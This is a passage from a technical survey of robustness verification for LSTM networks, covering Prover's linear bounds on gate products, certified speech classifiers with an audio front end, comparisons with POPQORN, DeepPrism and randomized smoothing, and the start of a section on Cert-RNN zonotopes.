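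Prover draws $n$ points uniformly at random from the rectangle, replaces the integral with a sum over them, and enforces the constraint only at those points. This leaves a linear program with three unknowns and $n$ inequalities, which a standard solver solves exactly. Ryou and colleagues used 100 points.

The surface's heights at the sampled points are constants, so minimizing the sum means making the plane as high as possible at the average of those points. The inequalities limit the plane's height, and the best plane usually touches the surface at three of the sampled points.

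Between the samples, the plane may cut through the surface. Prover therefore computes the smallest clearance over the whole rectangle,

$$\Delta = \min_{(v,z) \in R} D(v,z), \qquad D(v,z) = \sigma(v)\tanh(z) - (\alpha v + \beta z + \kappa),$$

and replaces $\kappa$ with $\kappa + \Delta$. Since the plane touches the surface at some samples, $\Delta$ is never positive, and the shift lowers the plane by its worst violation. Upper planes work the same way with the directions reversed.

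Four samples are enough to do this by hand. Let $v$ range over $[0.4, 1.6]$ and $z$ over $[0.23, 0.77]$, and sample the points (0.7, 0.365), (1.3, 0.365), (0.7, 0.635) and (1.3, 0.635). The surface has heights 0.234, 0.275, 0.375 and 0.441 there. One solution of the linear program is the plane through the first three, $0.069v + 0.524z - 0.006$. At the corners of the rectangle it compares with the surface as follows:

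| Corner $(v, z)$ | Surface | Fitted plane | Violation | Shifted plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.23) | 0.135 | 0.142 | 0.007 | 0.104 |
| (1.6, 0.23) | 0.188 | 0.225 | 0.036 | 0.186 |
| (0.4, 0.77) | 0.387 | 0.425 | 0.038 | 0.387 |
| (1.6, 0.77) | 0.538 | 0.508 | none | 0.470 |

The worst violation is 0.038, so the shift changes the constant from $-0.006$ to $-0.044$. The average gap between the shifted plane and the surface is 0.042. No valid lower plane can have an average gap below 0.041, so even these four samples give a nearly optimal plane.

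The method comes from *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), which dealt with rotated and rescaled images. Its verifier sampled values of the rotation angle $\varphi$ and used a linear program to bound each pixel's brightness by a linear function of the angle. For one pixel and five sampled angles, the lower line was $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$. The verifier then searched for the worst violation, where the line rose furthest above the true brightness, by splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces until the answer was within a tolerance of 0.02. It found a violation of 0.08 and lowered the line by the violation plus the tolerance, to $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$. Prover needs neither the search nor the tolerance, because simple equations give every point where a gate product's worst violation can occur.

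### Where the worst violation can lie

A smooth function on a rectangle takes its smallest value at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along that edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Write $s = \sigma(v)$ and $t = \tanh(z)$. The partial derivatives of the clearance are

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial v} = s(1-s)\,t - \alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial z} = s(1-t^2) - \beta.$$

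On the two edges where $v$ is fixed, $s$ is a known number and the second derivative formula gives $t = \pm\sqrt{1 - \beta/s}$. On the two edges where $z$ is fixed, $t$ is known and the first gives $s(1-s) = \alpha/t$, a quadratic equation in $s$. In the interior both derivatives must vanish. Solving the first for $t = \alpha/(s(1-s))$ and substituting it into the second gives $s(s-\beta)(1-s)^2 = \alpha^2$, or written out,

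$$s^4 - (2+\beta)s^3 + (1+2\beta)s^2 - \beta s - \alpha^2 = 0.$$

Each edge contributes at most two roots and the quartic at most four, so with the four corners there are at most 16 candidates. Prover discards any that lie outside the rectangle, evaluates the clearance at the rest and takes the smallest value as $\Delta$. Some of the roots may be maxima, but including them cannot change the minimum.

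Second derivatives narrow down when the quartic matters. An interior extremum requires

$$s > \frac{1+t^2}{1+3t^2},$$

which is always more than one half, so $v$ must be positive. Such a point is a minimum only if $z$ is negative, and a maximum only if $z$ is positive. On a rectangle where both inputs are positive, the surface also bends downwards along each axis, so a lower plane has its worst violation at one of the four corners. That is why checking the corners was enough in the example above.

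The forget-gate product $\sigma(v)z$ is simpler. Subtracting a plane from a surface leaves its second derivatives unchanged, and for this product they are

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial v^2} = s(1-s)(1-2s)z, \qquad \frac{\partial^2}{\partial z^2} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial^2}{\partial v\,\partial z} = s(1-s).$$

The matrix of second derivatives is the Hessian, and an interior minimum or maximum would need its determinant to be at least zero. Here the determinant is

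$$s(1-s)(1-2s)z \cdot 0 - \big(s(1-s)\big)^2 = -\big(s(1-s)\big)^2,$$

which is negative everywhere. Any stationary point is therefore a saddle, from which the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. The edges with fixed $v$ need no roots either, because the product is linear in $z$ along them. That leaves the four corners and up to four roots of $s(1-s) = \alpha/z$ on the edges with fixed $z$.

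The same method works for other operations if their derivatives lead to equations that are easy to solve. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, used Prover's planes for the LSTM layers of networks that read text in photographs, and worked out the corresponding candidate points for a quotient $x/y$ with positive $y$. The Hessian determinant is $-1/y^4$, so there is again no interior extremum, and the candidates are the four corners and at most two roots on the edges. They considered using this method to bound softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by a division, but chose provably tighter bounds from other work.

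### What more samples guarantee

Let $L_n$ be the volume between the surface and Prover's plane after sampling $n$ points, and let $L^*$ be the smallest volume that any valid plane can achieve. Ryou and colleagues adapt a theorem from the work on image rotations: for every $\delta > 0$ there is a number $N_\delta$ such that, with high probability,

$$|L_n - L^*| < \delta \quad \text{for all } n > N_\delta.$$

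The original theorem of Balunović and colleagues has $\delta + \varepsilon$ on the right-hand side, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance of their search for the worst violation. Prover computes the worst violation exactly, which removes $\varepsilon$.

The theorem concerns only tightness. A plane fitted to too few points may be loose, but the shift makes it valid, so the "high probability" in the theorem does not make the robustness proof probabilistic. The theorem gives no formula for $N_\delta$, so it does not show how close 100 points come to the optimum. It also covers only a single product over a given rectangle. In a network, that rectangle comes from earlier relaxations and may be much larger than the set of values the product's inputs can take.

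### Why the tightest plane may be the wrong one

Even an exact solution to the volume problem may not give the best bound on the margin. The volume counts every point of the rectangle equally, but the two inputs of a gate product depend on the same frames and cannot take every combination of values. Back-substitution also evaluates the final linear bound only at its worst input, so a plane that is tight near that input can be more useful than one with a smaller average gap. In the one-unit ReLU network used to introduce POPQORN, the lower line that enclosed the smaller area likewise gave the looser final bound.

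There may also be no single tightest plane. A plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre. In the hand calculation, a valid lower plane cannot be above the surface at the corners (1.6, 0.23) and (0.4, 0.77), where the surface's heights are 0.188 and 0.387. The centre is halfway between these corners, so the plane's height there is at most the average of those two heights. Every valid plane that touches the surface at both corners reaches this limit, and there are infinitely many of them because they can tilt around the line through the two points of contact. They all leave the same volume between the plane and the surface, but they can lead to different bounds on the margin.

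### Five candidates and their weights

For each side of each product, the OPT version computes five candidate planes, $P_0, \dots, P_4$, from which back-substitution can choose. One is fitted to samples from the whole rectangle, and the other four are fitted to samples from the triangles formed by cutting the rectangle along each diagonal in turn. A plane fitted to a triangle is tight there, but Prover still shifts it by the worst violation over the whole rectangle, so all five candidates are valid everywhere in the rectangle.

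Prover then uses a weighted average of the candidates:

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{4}\lambda_k P_k, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k}}{e^{\theta_0} + \dots + e^{\theta_4}}.$$

The formula on the right is the softmax function. It turns any five numbers $\theta_k$ into positive weights that add up to 1. If every $P_k$ lies below a surface $h$, then so does their average:

$$P = \sum_k \lambda_k P_k \le \sum_k \lambda_k h = h.$$

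The inequality requires nonnegative weights, and the final equality requires them to add up to 1. Weights of 2 and $-1$ add up to 1, but the resulting plane could rise above the surface.

Each lower and each upper plane has its own five weights. For a fixed set of weights, back-substitution returns a lower bound on the margin against one rival class. The calculation consists of additions, multiplications and choices by sign, so the software used to train neural networks can compute how the bound changes with each $\theta_k$. Prover starts from random values and follows this gradient to raise the bound. Once the bound is above zero, Prover has proved that this rival cannot win and moves on to the next one. If the bound is not above zero after 100 rounds, Prover reports that it could not certify the input.

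Every choice of weights in Prover gives a valid plane, so its gradient descent can stop at any time and still return a sound bound, whereas a wrong step in POPQORN's gradient descent can make a plane invalid. Prover also runs the descent only once per rival class.

The tuning is not guaranteed to find the best weights. A coefficient in the final bound multiplies slopes from several time steps, and their weights with them, so following the gradient can lead to weights that are only locally best. The search is also limited to planes between the five candidates. Ryou and colleagues suggest cutting the rectangle into more pieces if a proof still fails, and Lin and colleagues later tested finer divisions.

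### One cell, worked through

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method with a single LSTM step that has two hidden units and reads one number $x$ in $[-1.2, 1.2]$. All four gates share the same weights, so every pre-activation is $x$ in the first unit and $0.5x + 1$ in the second. The cell state starts at zero, which removes the forget-gate product and leaves

$$c = \sigma(i) \odot \tanh(g), \qquad h = \sigma(o) \odot \tanh(c),$$

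where $i$, $g$ and $o$ now stand for pre-activations. The two entries of $h$ are the class scores, and the second class should win. The verifier has to show that $h_2 - h_1$ is positive for every $x$. The true margin is smallest at $x = 1.2$, where it is about 0.10.

To bound $h_2 = \sigma(o_2)\tanh(c_2)$ from below, Prover needs the ranges of $o_2$ and $c_2$. The range of $o_2$ is $[0.4, 1.6]$. The paper gives $[-0.79, 0.62]$ for $c_2$, which cannot be right for these weights. Both $i_2$ and $g_2$ lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so $c_2$ ranges from $\sigma(0.4)\tanh(0.4) \approx 0.23$ to $\sigma(1.6)\tanh(1.6) \approx 0.77$. The cell reaches the upper value at $x = 1.2$, and the printed interval excludes it.

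The corrected ranges form the rectangle from the hand calculation. The paper's lower plane for $h_2$ is $0.04o_2 + 0.46c_2 + 0.01$, and one of its other candidates is $0.13o_2 + 0.63c_2 - 0.17$. At the four corners they have these heights:

| Corner $(o_2, c_2)$ | Surface | $0.04o_2 + 0.46c_2 + 0.01$ | $0.13o_2 + 0.63c_2 - 0.17$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.23) | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| (1.6, 0.23) | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.183 |
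| (0.4, 0.77) | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.367 |
| (1.6, 0.77) | 0.538 | 0.428 | 0.523 |

Both planes lie below the surface at every corner. Since both inputs are positive, this makes them valid on the whole rectangle. The first plane would not be valid on the printed interval, because at $o_2 = 1.6$ and $c_2 = -0.79$ its height is $-0.29$, which is above the surface at $-0.55$. So the error seems to be in the printed interval, not in the plane.

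Ignoring rounding, each plane touches the surface at three corners, and both touch it at (1.6, 0.23) and (0.4, 0.77). They belong to the family of equally tight planes described above. The first is close to the surface at the low corner and loose at the high one, and the second is the reverse.

The paper's other planes for this example are

$$c_2 \ge 0.07i_2 + 0.27g_2 + 0.09, \qquad h_1 \le -0.09o_1 + 0.66c_1 + 0.14, \qquad c_1 \le -0.04i_1 + 0.38g_1 + 0.25.$$

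With the first candidate for $h_2$, substituting back to $x$ gives $h_2 \ge 0.098x + 0.248$ and $h_1 \le 0.134x + 0.305$. The margin is then at least $-0.036x - 0.057$. This bound falls to $-0.10$ at $x = 1.2$, so the proof fails. The paper reports $-0.11$, and the difference comes from rounding the coefficients to two decimals.

The bound is lowest at $x = 1.2$, which is also where the first candidate is loosest. At that input, $o_2$ and $c_2$ are at the high corner, and the plane lies 0.11 below the surface. The second candidate is much tighter there, but simply switching to it moves the problem to the other end of the input range. The tuned weights for the five candidates are 0.09, 0.13, 0.34, 0.09 and 0.35. Three of the five planes coincide with the first candidate and two with the second, so the mixture is 31% of the first and 69% of the second. With the other planes held fixed, the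 three choices give:

| Lower plane for $h_2$ | Bound on the margin | Worst $x$ | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04o_2 + 0.46c_2 + 0.01$ | $-0.036x - 0.057$ | 1.2 | $-0.10$ |
| $0.13o_2 + 0.63c_2 - 0.17$ | $0.038x - 0.074$ | $-1.2$ | $-0.12$ |
| Mixture, $0.10o_2 + 0.58c_2 - 0.11$ | $0.014x - 0.066$ | $-1.2$ | $-0.08$ |

The mixture gives a better bound than either plane alone. One plane makes the bound slope down in $x$ and the other makes it slope up, so averaging them flattens the bound and raises its lowest point. The gain of about 0.02 is not enough to prove robustness. Ryou and colleagues tune the planes for the other products in the same way, which raises the lower bound on the margin to 0.01. This proves robustness, though the bound is still well below the true minimum of 0.10.

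### Comparison with POPQORN

In the test that changed one image slice at a time, both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN at every slice position. The comparison used only ten images because POPQORN was slow. For changes to the first slice, the LP version took 65 seconds per image on average, the OPT version 348 seconds and POPQORN 2,160 seconds.

The speed difference is consistent with how the two verifiers work. The network has 7 slices and 32 hidden units, which gives 672 products. For a given $\varepsilon$, the LP version solves 1,344 linear programs with three unknowns each, while POPQORN runs 1,344 gradient searches.

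Prover's larger radii may not come from its planes alone, because it also bounds the margin between the two scores directly, while POPQORN bounds each score separately. Testing POPQORN's planes with a direct bound on the margin would show how much each change contributes.

### More layers, more units and motion sensors

Ryou and colleagues then allowed changes to every slice at once and varied the size of the network. These are the results for 4 slices and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, as shares of the first 100 images that each network classified correctly:

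| LSTM layers | Hidden units per layer | Test accuracy | Proved by LP | Proved by OPT | Running time of OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 96.1% | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 2 | 32 | 96.7% | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 3 | 32 | 95.8% | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 1 | 64 | 97.3% | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 1 | 128 | 97.1% | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |

Adding layers sharply reduces the share of images that LP can prove robust, but not the share that OPT can. At three layers, OPT proves 95% of the images robust and LP only 65%. So about 30 of the 100 images are robust, but LP can't prove it because its bounds are too loose.

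The rise in OPT's share from 91% to 95% is less informative. Ryou and colleagues suggest it occurs because a deeper network has more weights to tune, and so more combinations of planes that might succeed. But each row is a different trained network, and the deeper ones may be more robust. The difference is also only four images.

Results for the LP version also depend on the network. When Lin and colleagues ran Prover with a single plane per side at $\varepsilon = 0.012$, it proved 45% of inputs for the one-layer network, 49% for the two-layer network and 25% for the three-layer network. The three-layer network is again the hardest, but the share of inputs proved does not fall steadily with depth.

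Tuning helps more as the perturbation grows. On the two-layer network, LP proves robustness for 73% of the images at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and OPT for 92%. At $\varepsilon = 0.013$, LP falls to 39% and OPT to 89%. Larger perturbations make the planes looser, which leaves more room for improvement, while at small perturbations the LP bounds are often already tight enough.

The largest network in the study has four LSTM layers with 256 hidden units each. It classifies recordings of human movement into six activities, using acceleration and rotation measured 50 times a second. Ryou and colleagues limited each recording to at most six seconds and cut it into half-second windows, which the network reads in order. Each hidden unit requires three products, so the network has 3,072 products per time step, compared with 96 in the single-layer digit network with 32 units. Its test accuracy is 88%.

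Prover certified some of the recordings, and OPT certified more of them than LP did at every perturbation size tested. Verification was also faster than for the much smaller speech classifiers in the same study. Prover repeats the final back-substitution and the tuning for each class it has to rule out, and there are five of these for the six-activity classifier, compared with 9 and 34 for the speech classifiers. The number of classes can therefore affect the running time more than network size does.

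Later verifiers have improved on these bounds without changing the basic approach. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) reports a new run of Prover on its own 7-slice digit network with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Prover verified 63 of 100 images, while α,β-CROWN, a successor of α-CROWN that also tunes its linear bounds, verified 82 without splitting. Attacks succeeded on two of the images, so Prover left 35 undecided and α,β-CROWN 16.

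## Speech classifiers: bounding the audio front end as well as the network

A speech classifier usually has a front end that converts the waveform, a long list of sample values, into a few energy values per frame, which the network takes as input. Ryou and colleagues extended Prover's back-substitution through this front end and obtained the first certificates for LSTM speech classifiers.

### Why the certificate starts at the waveform

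An attacker who adds a sound to a recording changes its samples. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) followed gradients back to the samples through the front end of DeepSpeech, an LSTM system that transcribes speech. They could make it transcribe any recording they tried as any phrase they chose.

A certificate that lets each energy reading vary by up to $\varepsilon$ does not cover this attack unless the verifier also proves that the attacker's sound keeps every reading within $\varepsilon$. This is hard to prove because the readings are logarithms, and a sound too faint to matter in a loud frequency band can multiply the energy of a quiet band many times over. The readings also move together because they all come from the same samples, so one small sound usually cannot push each of them to its own worst value. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation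 Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, point out more generally that a ball of such readings does not correspond to any ball of waveforms, so their radii are not directly comparable.

### Four stages, two of them linear

The usual front end first subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which weakens the low frequencies. It then cuts the signal into frames and fades out the edges of each frame with a bell-shaped window. A discrete Fourier transform gives one complex number per frequency, whose squared magnitude is the power at that frequency. Triangular filters, spaced according to human hearing (the Mel scale), add up the powers in each band, and the front end takes the logarithm of each sum.

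Ryou and colleagues regroup these steps into four stages:

$$Y = SM_1, \qquad \Theta = Y \odot Y, \qquad \tilde{X} = \Theta M_2, \qquad X = \log \tilde{X}.$$

Each row of $S$ holds the samples of one frame. The matrix $M_1$ combines the subtraction, the window and the Fourier transform, with separate columns for the real and imaginary parts so that every entry is a real number. $M_2$ adds the squares of the two parts and applies the Mel filters. DeepPoly handles matrix products exactly, so only the square and the logarithm need relaxations.

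### Bounding the square

For $l \le y \le u$, the lines that leave the least area are

$$(u+l)\,y - \left(\frac{u+l}{2}\right)^2 \;\le\; y^2 \;\le\; (u+l)\,y - ul.$$

The upper line is the chord between the end points, and the lower line is the tangent at the midpoint. They are parallel, with a relaxation gap of $(u-l)^2/4$, so doubling the range quadruples the gap.

The tangent can be negative even though a square cannot. On the range $[1, 5]$ the tangent is $6y - 9$, which is $-3$ at $y = 1$. In general, on a range $[l, u]$ with $l > 0$, the tangent is negative at $y = l$ when $u > 3l$. In a feedforward image classifier this would only loosen the bounds. In the audio front end, the next stage adds up the squares and the one after takes a logarithm, which is undefined at zero and below. If the lower bound on the sum were negative, Prover could not relax the logarithm.

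Prover therefore moves the point of tangency closer to zero when the midpoint tangent would dip too low. For positive $l$ the new line is

$$2ty - t^2, \qquad t = l + \sqrt{l^2 - \delta},$$

which equals exactly $\delta$ at $y = l$. Ryou and colleagues set $\delta = 10^{-5}$ to leave room for rounding errors. On $[1, 5]$ the line is almost $4y - 4$. It stays positive, but at $y = 5$ it lies 9 below the curve, where the midpoint tangent lies only 4 below. Negative ranges get the mirror image.

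If the range contains zero, Prover uses 0, the best constant lower bound. The sum still has a positive lower bound as long as at least one square in the band does. Otherwise, the logarithm has no finite lower bound. This can happen in a silent frame, where the energy may really be zero, so no choice of lines would help. Adding a small constant before taking the logarithm would make the lower bound finite.

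### Bounding the logarithm

For $0 < l \le x \le u$, the bounds are

$$\log l + \frac{x-l}{u-l}\log\frac{u}{l} \;\le\; \log x \;\le\; \frac{2x}{u+l} - 1 + \log\frac{u+l}{2}.$$

This time the chord lies below the curve and the midpoint tangent lies above it. Ryou and colleagues describe the upper line as parallel to the chord, but this does not match their formula. The formula is correct, because a line parallel to the chord through the point of tangency would cut the curve.

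The average gap between the two lines is

$$\log\frac{l+u}{2\sqrt{lu}},$$

which depends only on the ratio $u/l$. It is 0.06 when the energy can vary by a factor of 2, 0.55 for a factor of 10 and 1.62 for a factor of 100. Quiet bands therefore get the loosest bounds, since the same added sound changes their energy by the largest factor.

### Two samples by hand

A frame of two samples illustrates the benefit of the linear bounds. Let $s_1$ lie in $[2.5, 3.5]$ and $s_2$ in $[0.5, 1.5]$. For simplicity, we omit the subtraction and the window. The Fourier transform of two samples consists of their sum and difference, so $y_1 = s_1 + s_2$ lies in $[3, 5]$ and $y_2 = s_1 - s_2$ lies in $[1, 3]$. A single filter computes $y_1^2 + y_2^2$.

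Interval arithmetic puts the squares in $[9, 25]$ and $[1, 9]$ and the energy in $[10, 34]$. With the linear bounds,

$$y_1^2 + y_2^2 \le (8y_1 - 15) + (4y_2 - 3) = 12s_1 + 4s_2 - 18 \le 30.$$

Raising $s_2$ raises the sum but lowers the difference, and back-substitution accounts for this. The lower bound is 12 (ignoring $\delta$), and the true range is $[13, 29]$. The tighter range also reduces the logarithm's average gap from 0.18 to 0.10.

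Intervals do more damage further on, because they turn the network's input into a box in which every reading varies freely.

### What a decibel figure allows

Ryou and colleagues borrow their measure of perturbation size from Carlini and Wagner. It compares the largest change to any sample with the largest sample in the same recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}_s(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|s_i|}.$$

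Here $\delta$ is the added sound. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten, so $-100$ dB is one hundred-thousandth of the peak. The attacker can change all samples at once by up to this amount, as in the $p = \infty$ ball.

Many recordings store each sample as a 16-bit integer with magnitude at most 32,768, so the smallest possible change, 1, is about $-90$ dB relative to that maximum. The last column below is for a recording that reaches the maximum; the allowed change is smaller for quieter recordings.

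| Perturbation | Share of the peak | 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|
| $-110$ dB | 0.0000032 | 0.10 |
| $-100$ dB | 0.00001 | 0.33 |
| $-90$ dB | 0.000032 | 1.04 |
| $-80$ dB | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| $-70$ dB | 0.00032 | 10.4 |

At $-100$ dB, the ball contains no 16-bit recording except the original, because any other file would differ by at least one whole step somewhere. At $-90$ dB, other files fit only if the recording peaks above 31,622, and at $-80$ dB the peak must reach 10,000. The certificates are still informative for systems that process sound at higher precision, but for a stored 16-bit file, a proof at $-100$ dB adds nothing to running the classifier once.

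### The 2021 experiments

Ryou and colleagues trained one classifier on the Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD), in which six people say the ten digits, and one on Google Speech Commands, a collection of single spoken words. Both networks pass the energy readings through a ReLU layer and then two LSTM layers.

| | FSDD | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 | 35 |
| Sampling rate | 8 kHz | 16 kHz, reduced to 8 kHz |
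| Frame | 256 samples, a new one every 200 | 1,024 samples |
| Mel bands | 10 | 10 |
| ReLU units | 40 | 50 |
| LSTM units per layer | 32 | 50 |
| Test accuracy | 83.6% | 80% |

An FSDD recording has 14.7 frames on average, so there are about 2,800 gate products to bound. The paper gives no frame count for Speech Commands, but a one-second clip would fill about eight frames if they do not overlap.

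Ryou and colleagues tested Prover on the first 100 FSDD recordings that the network classified correctly. The LP version certified 86% of them at $-90$ dB and 70% at $-80$ dB. The OPT version, which uses tuned planes, certified more than LP, and about twice as many at $-70$ dB.

They then replaced the linear bounds for the square and the logarithm with intervals and kept the rest of the LP version unchanged. The certified share fell from 86% to 61% at $-90$ dB and from 70% to 20% at $-80$ dB. Both runs use the same network and recordings, so the looser front-end bounds account for the whole drop. The drop also shows how much precision a verifier can lose by converting a waveform ball into a box of energy readings, even when the conversion is sound.

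Speech Commands was harder to certify, which Ryou and colleagues attribute to the 34 rival labels that Prover has to rule out for each word. OPT certified 75% of the correctly classified words at $-110$ dB and 46% at $-100$ dB. The second figure would be about 37% as a share of all words, including those the network gets wrong.

The longer frames may matter too. An attacker can match the sign of every sample's change to one frequency, so the range of a Fourier output grows in proportion to the frame length. Ignoring the initial subtraction, the range extends about $88\varepsilon$ to either side for 256 samples and $350\varepsilon$ for 1,024, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to a sample. The output for a steady tone grows just as fast, but the output for a noisy sound such as "s" grows only with the square root of the frame length. Retraining the Speech Commands network with short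 frames would show how much of the difference comes from frame length.

### The same tests in 2025

Lin and colleagues reran Prover alongside their own verifier, DeepPrism, which fits the upper and lower planes of a product together, and RNN-Guard, which is based on zonotopes. The first three columns of results use a single plane or enclosure per product. The last column gives the best result from tuned mixtures of planes, with a choice of eight ways to divide the rectangle.

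| Dataset | Perturbation | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism | Best tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | $-100$ dB | 20% | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| Speech Commands | $-95$ dB | 6% | 28% | 29% | 52% |
| Speech Commands | $-90$ dB | 0% | 14% | 14% | 35% |
| Speech Commands | $-80$ dB | 0% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| FSDD | $-90$ dB | 27% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| FSDD | $-85$ dB | 11% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
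| FSDD | $-80$ dB | 0% | 70% | 72% | 85% |

Prover's 86% and 70% on FSDD are the same as in 2021, so Lin and colleagues probably used the same network and recordings.

DeepPrism's single planes gain at most three percentage points over Prover in this table, while on the one-layer image network they raised the share of inputs proved robust from 45% to 83%. The front end, which the new planes do not touch, cannot alone explain the small gain. Tuned mixtures do not touch it either, yet they raise the share on Speech Commands from 46% to 67% at $-100$ dB. Better handling of the gates was therefore enough to prove at least another fifth of those words robust.

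The gain takes much more computing time. At $-100$ dB, the best mixture took 458 seconds per word, compared with 15 for the single planes. Adding planes also does not always help. With the rectangle cut into two triangles, the mixture certified only 31%, fewer than the single plane, probably because tuning failed to find good weights in the time allowed.

### How loud are real attacks?

The added sounds that Carlini and Wagner found averaged $-31$ dB, or 2.8% of the peak, and 95% of them lay between $-15$ and $-45$ dB. A better loss function lowered the average to $-38$ dB, but those attacks worked reliably only against a simpler method of turning the network's output into text. Even a change at $-45$ dB is 56 times the $-80$ dB limit and 560 times the $-100$ dB limit.

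*WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences against audio attacks, measures changes to the audio in 16-bit steps. It lists a maximum change of 100 steps for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 400 for two later attacks, and describes a change of 500 as fairly perceptible. The FSDD certificates at $-90$ dB cover a change of one step.

But these attacks had to produce an entire chosen phrase. Changing a single word label to any other may take a much smaller perturbation. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier without any knowledge of its internals and got the label they wanted 87% of the time. They changed only the least significant bits of some samples. The size of the change depends on how many bits are altered. Altering the lowest two can move a sample by up to 3 steps, which a certificate at $-80$ dB might cover, while altering the lowest eight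 can move it by up to 255. Attacks on the certified FSDD and Speech Commands networks would show how far the certificates fall short.

The certificates do not cover ordinary background noise either. Carlini and Wagner compare $-31$ dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. That background is about 280 times the $-80$ dB limit in amplitude. Ryou and colleagues showed that a verifier can carry a guarantee from raw samples through a real front end and an LSTM, but the certified radii are too small to protect a user from a malicious sound or even the noise of a fan.

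### Later certificates for audio

Lin and colleagues' results appear to be the newest waveform certificates for a recurrent speech classifier. The splitting method that Lin and Hong published in 2026 has been tested only on images and pen strokes.

Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, used star sets on LSTMs that recognize types of noise and Japanese vowels. They perturbed extracted features, so the percentages they report are not guarantees for perturbed waveforms. The method is also probably unsound, because its rule for multiplying two star sets multiplies the centres but does not rescale the vectors around them. For example, if two numbers each range over $[1, 3]$, with centre 2 and a spread of 1, their product ranges over $[1, 9]$. The rule gives a centre of 4 with two spreads of 1, which covers only $[2, 6]$.

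For the same LSTM, Pal and Johnson report that 68% of vowel sequences are robust when one feature changes by 50% of the mean at every time step, and 75% when all twelve do. This looks odd because changing all twelve is the stronger attack and should not leave more sequences robust, unless the two tests scale the change differently.

Other recent audio certificates use randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes a majority vote. Park and colleagues applied it to waveforms from Speech Commands, with a convolutional network and 12 labels. The smoothed classifier correctly labeled about 92% of the test clips with a certified radius above zero. At the highest noise level, the median Euclidean radius covers any change of up to $-66$ dB per sample relative to the recording's average (root-mean-square) level. If the peak is ten times that level,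 this is $-86$ dB on Prover's scale, a larger change than the $-100$ dB at which OPT certified 46%. The comparison is rough, because the networks and label sets differ. The smoothing guarantee also holds only with 99.9% confidence for each clip, and it applies to the vote over noisy copies, which takes thousands of runs of the network.

Smoothing has not produced certificates that cover strong attacks either. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, attacked a spoken dialogue system with sounds at the loudest level that the speech can hide from a listener. Up to 91.7% of the attacks succeeded on the undefended system. The certificate for their smoothed version covers only sounds up to about 26 dB below that level, or a twentieth of the amplitude.

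## 2021 to 2023: Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard push zonotopes forward through time

POPQORN and Prover compute each bound by substituting back to the input, so they go over the early time steps repeatedly. Cert-RNN, which Du and colleagues published in 2021, goes through the sequence once, in the same order as the network. It carries forward a zonotope that contains every state the network could have reached so far. RNN-Guard, its 2023 successor, adds an interval for each variable and uses the bounds to train networks.

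### Carrying the set forward

When each entry of a frame can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the verifier writes it as its original value plus $\varepsilon\eta$, with a separate noise symbol $\eta$ for every entry. Weight matrices act on these expressions exactly. For a nonlinear operation $f$ with inputs $z_1, z_2, \dots$, Cert-RNN finds two parallel planes that enclose it,

$$a_1z_1 + a_2z_2 + \dots + C_1 \;\le\; f(z_1, z_2, \dots) \;\le\; a_1z_1 + a_2z_2 + \dots + C_2,$$

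and represents the output as

$$a_1z_1 + a_2z_2 + \dots + \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2} + \frac{C_2 - C_1}{2}\,\eta_{\text{new}}.$$

The coefficient of the new noise symbol is half the relaxation gap, so Cert-RNN searches for slopes that minimize $C_2 - C_1$. If all slopes are zero, the planes are horizontal and the result is an ordinary interval.

Because the output keeps the noise symbols of its inputs, later operations can cancel them. Suppose that $v = \eta_1$ and $z = 2 + \eta_1$ depend on the same input entry. Then $v$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and $z$ in $[1, 3]$, and on that rectangle

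$$0.462v + 0.5z - 0.232 \;\le\; \sigma(v)z \;\le\; 0.462v + 0.5z + 0.232.$$

The product becomes $1 + 0.962\eta_1 + 0.232\eta_2$. If the network then subtracts $v$, most of the $\eta_1$ term cancels, and the zonotope bounds the result to $[0.73, 1.27]$. The true range is $[1, 1.27]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[-0.73, 3.19]$.

With the same parallel planes and $p = \infty$, back-substitution gives exactly the same bounds as pushing zonotopes forward, because choosing the upper or lower plane by the sign of a coefficient has the same effect as setting $\eta_{\text{new}}$ to 1 or $-1$. The direction therefore does not in itself make the bounds tighter or looser. The two approaches differ in which planes they allow and how much work they repeat.

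### The lines for tanh

On a range that straddles zero, DeepZ, the feedforward verifier of Singh and colleagues, draws the same tanh lines as DeepPoly, which are far apart because they may not leave the interval from $\tanh(l)$ to $\tanh(u)$. Cert-RNN drops that requirement. As Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, describe it, both lines have the slope of the chord,

$$k = \frac{\tanh(u) - \tanh(l)}{u - l},$$

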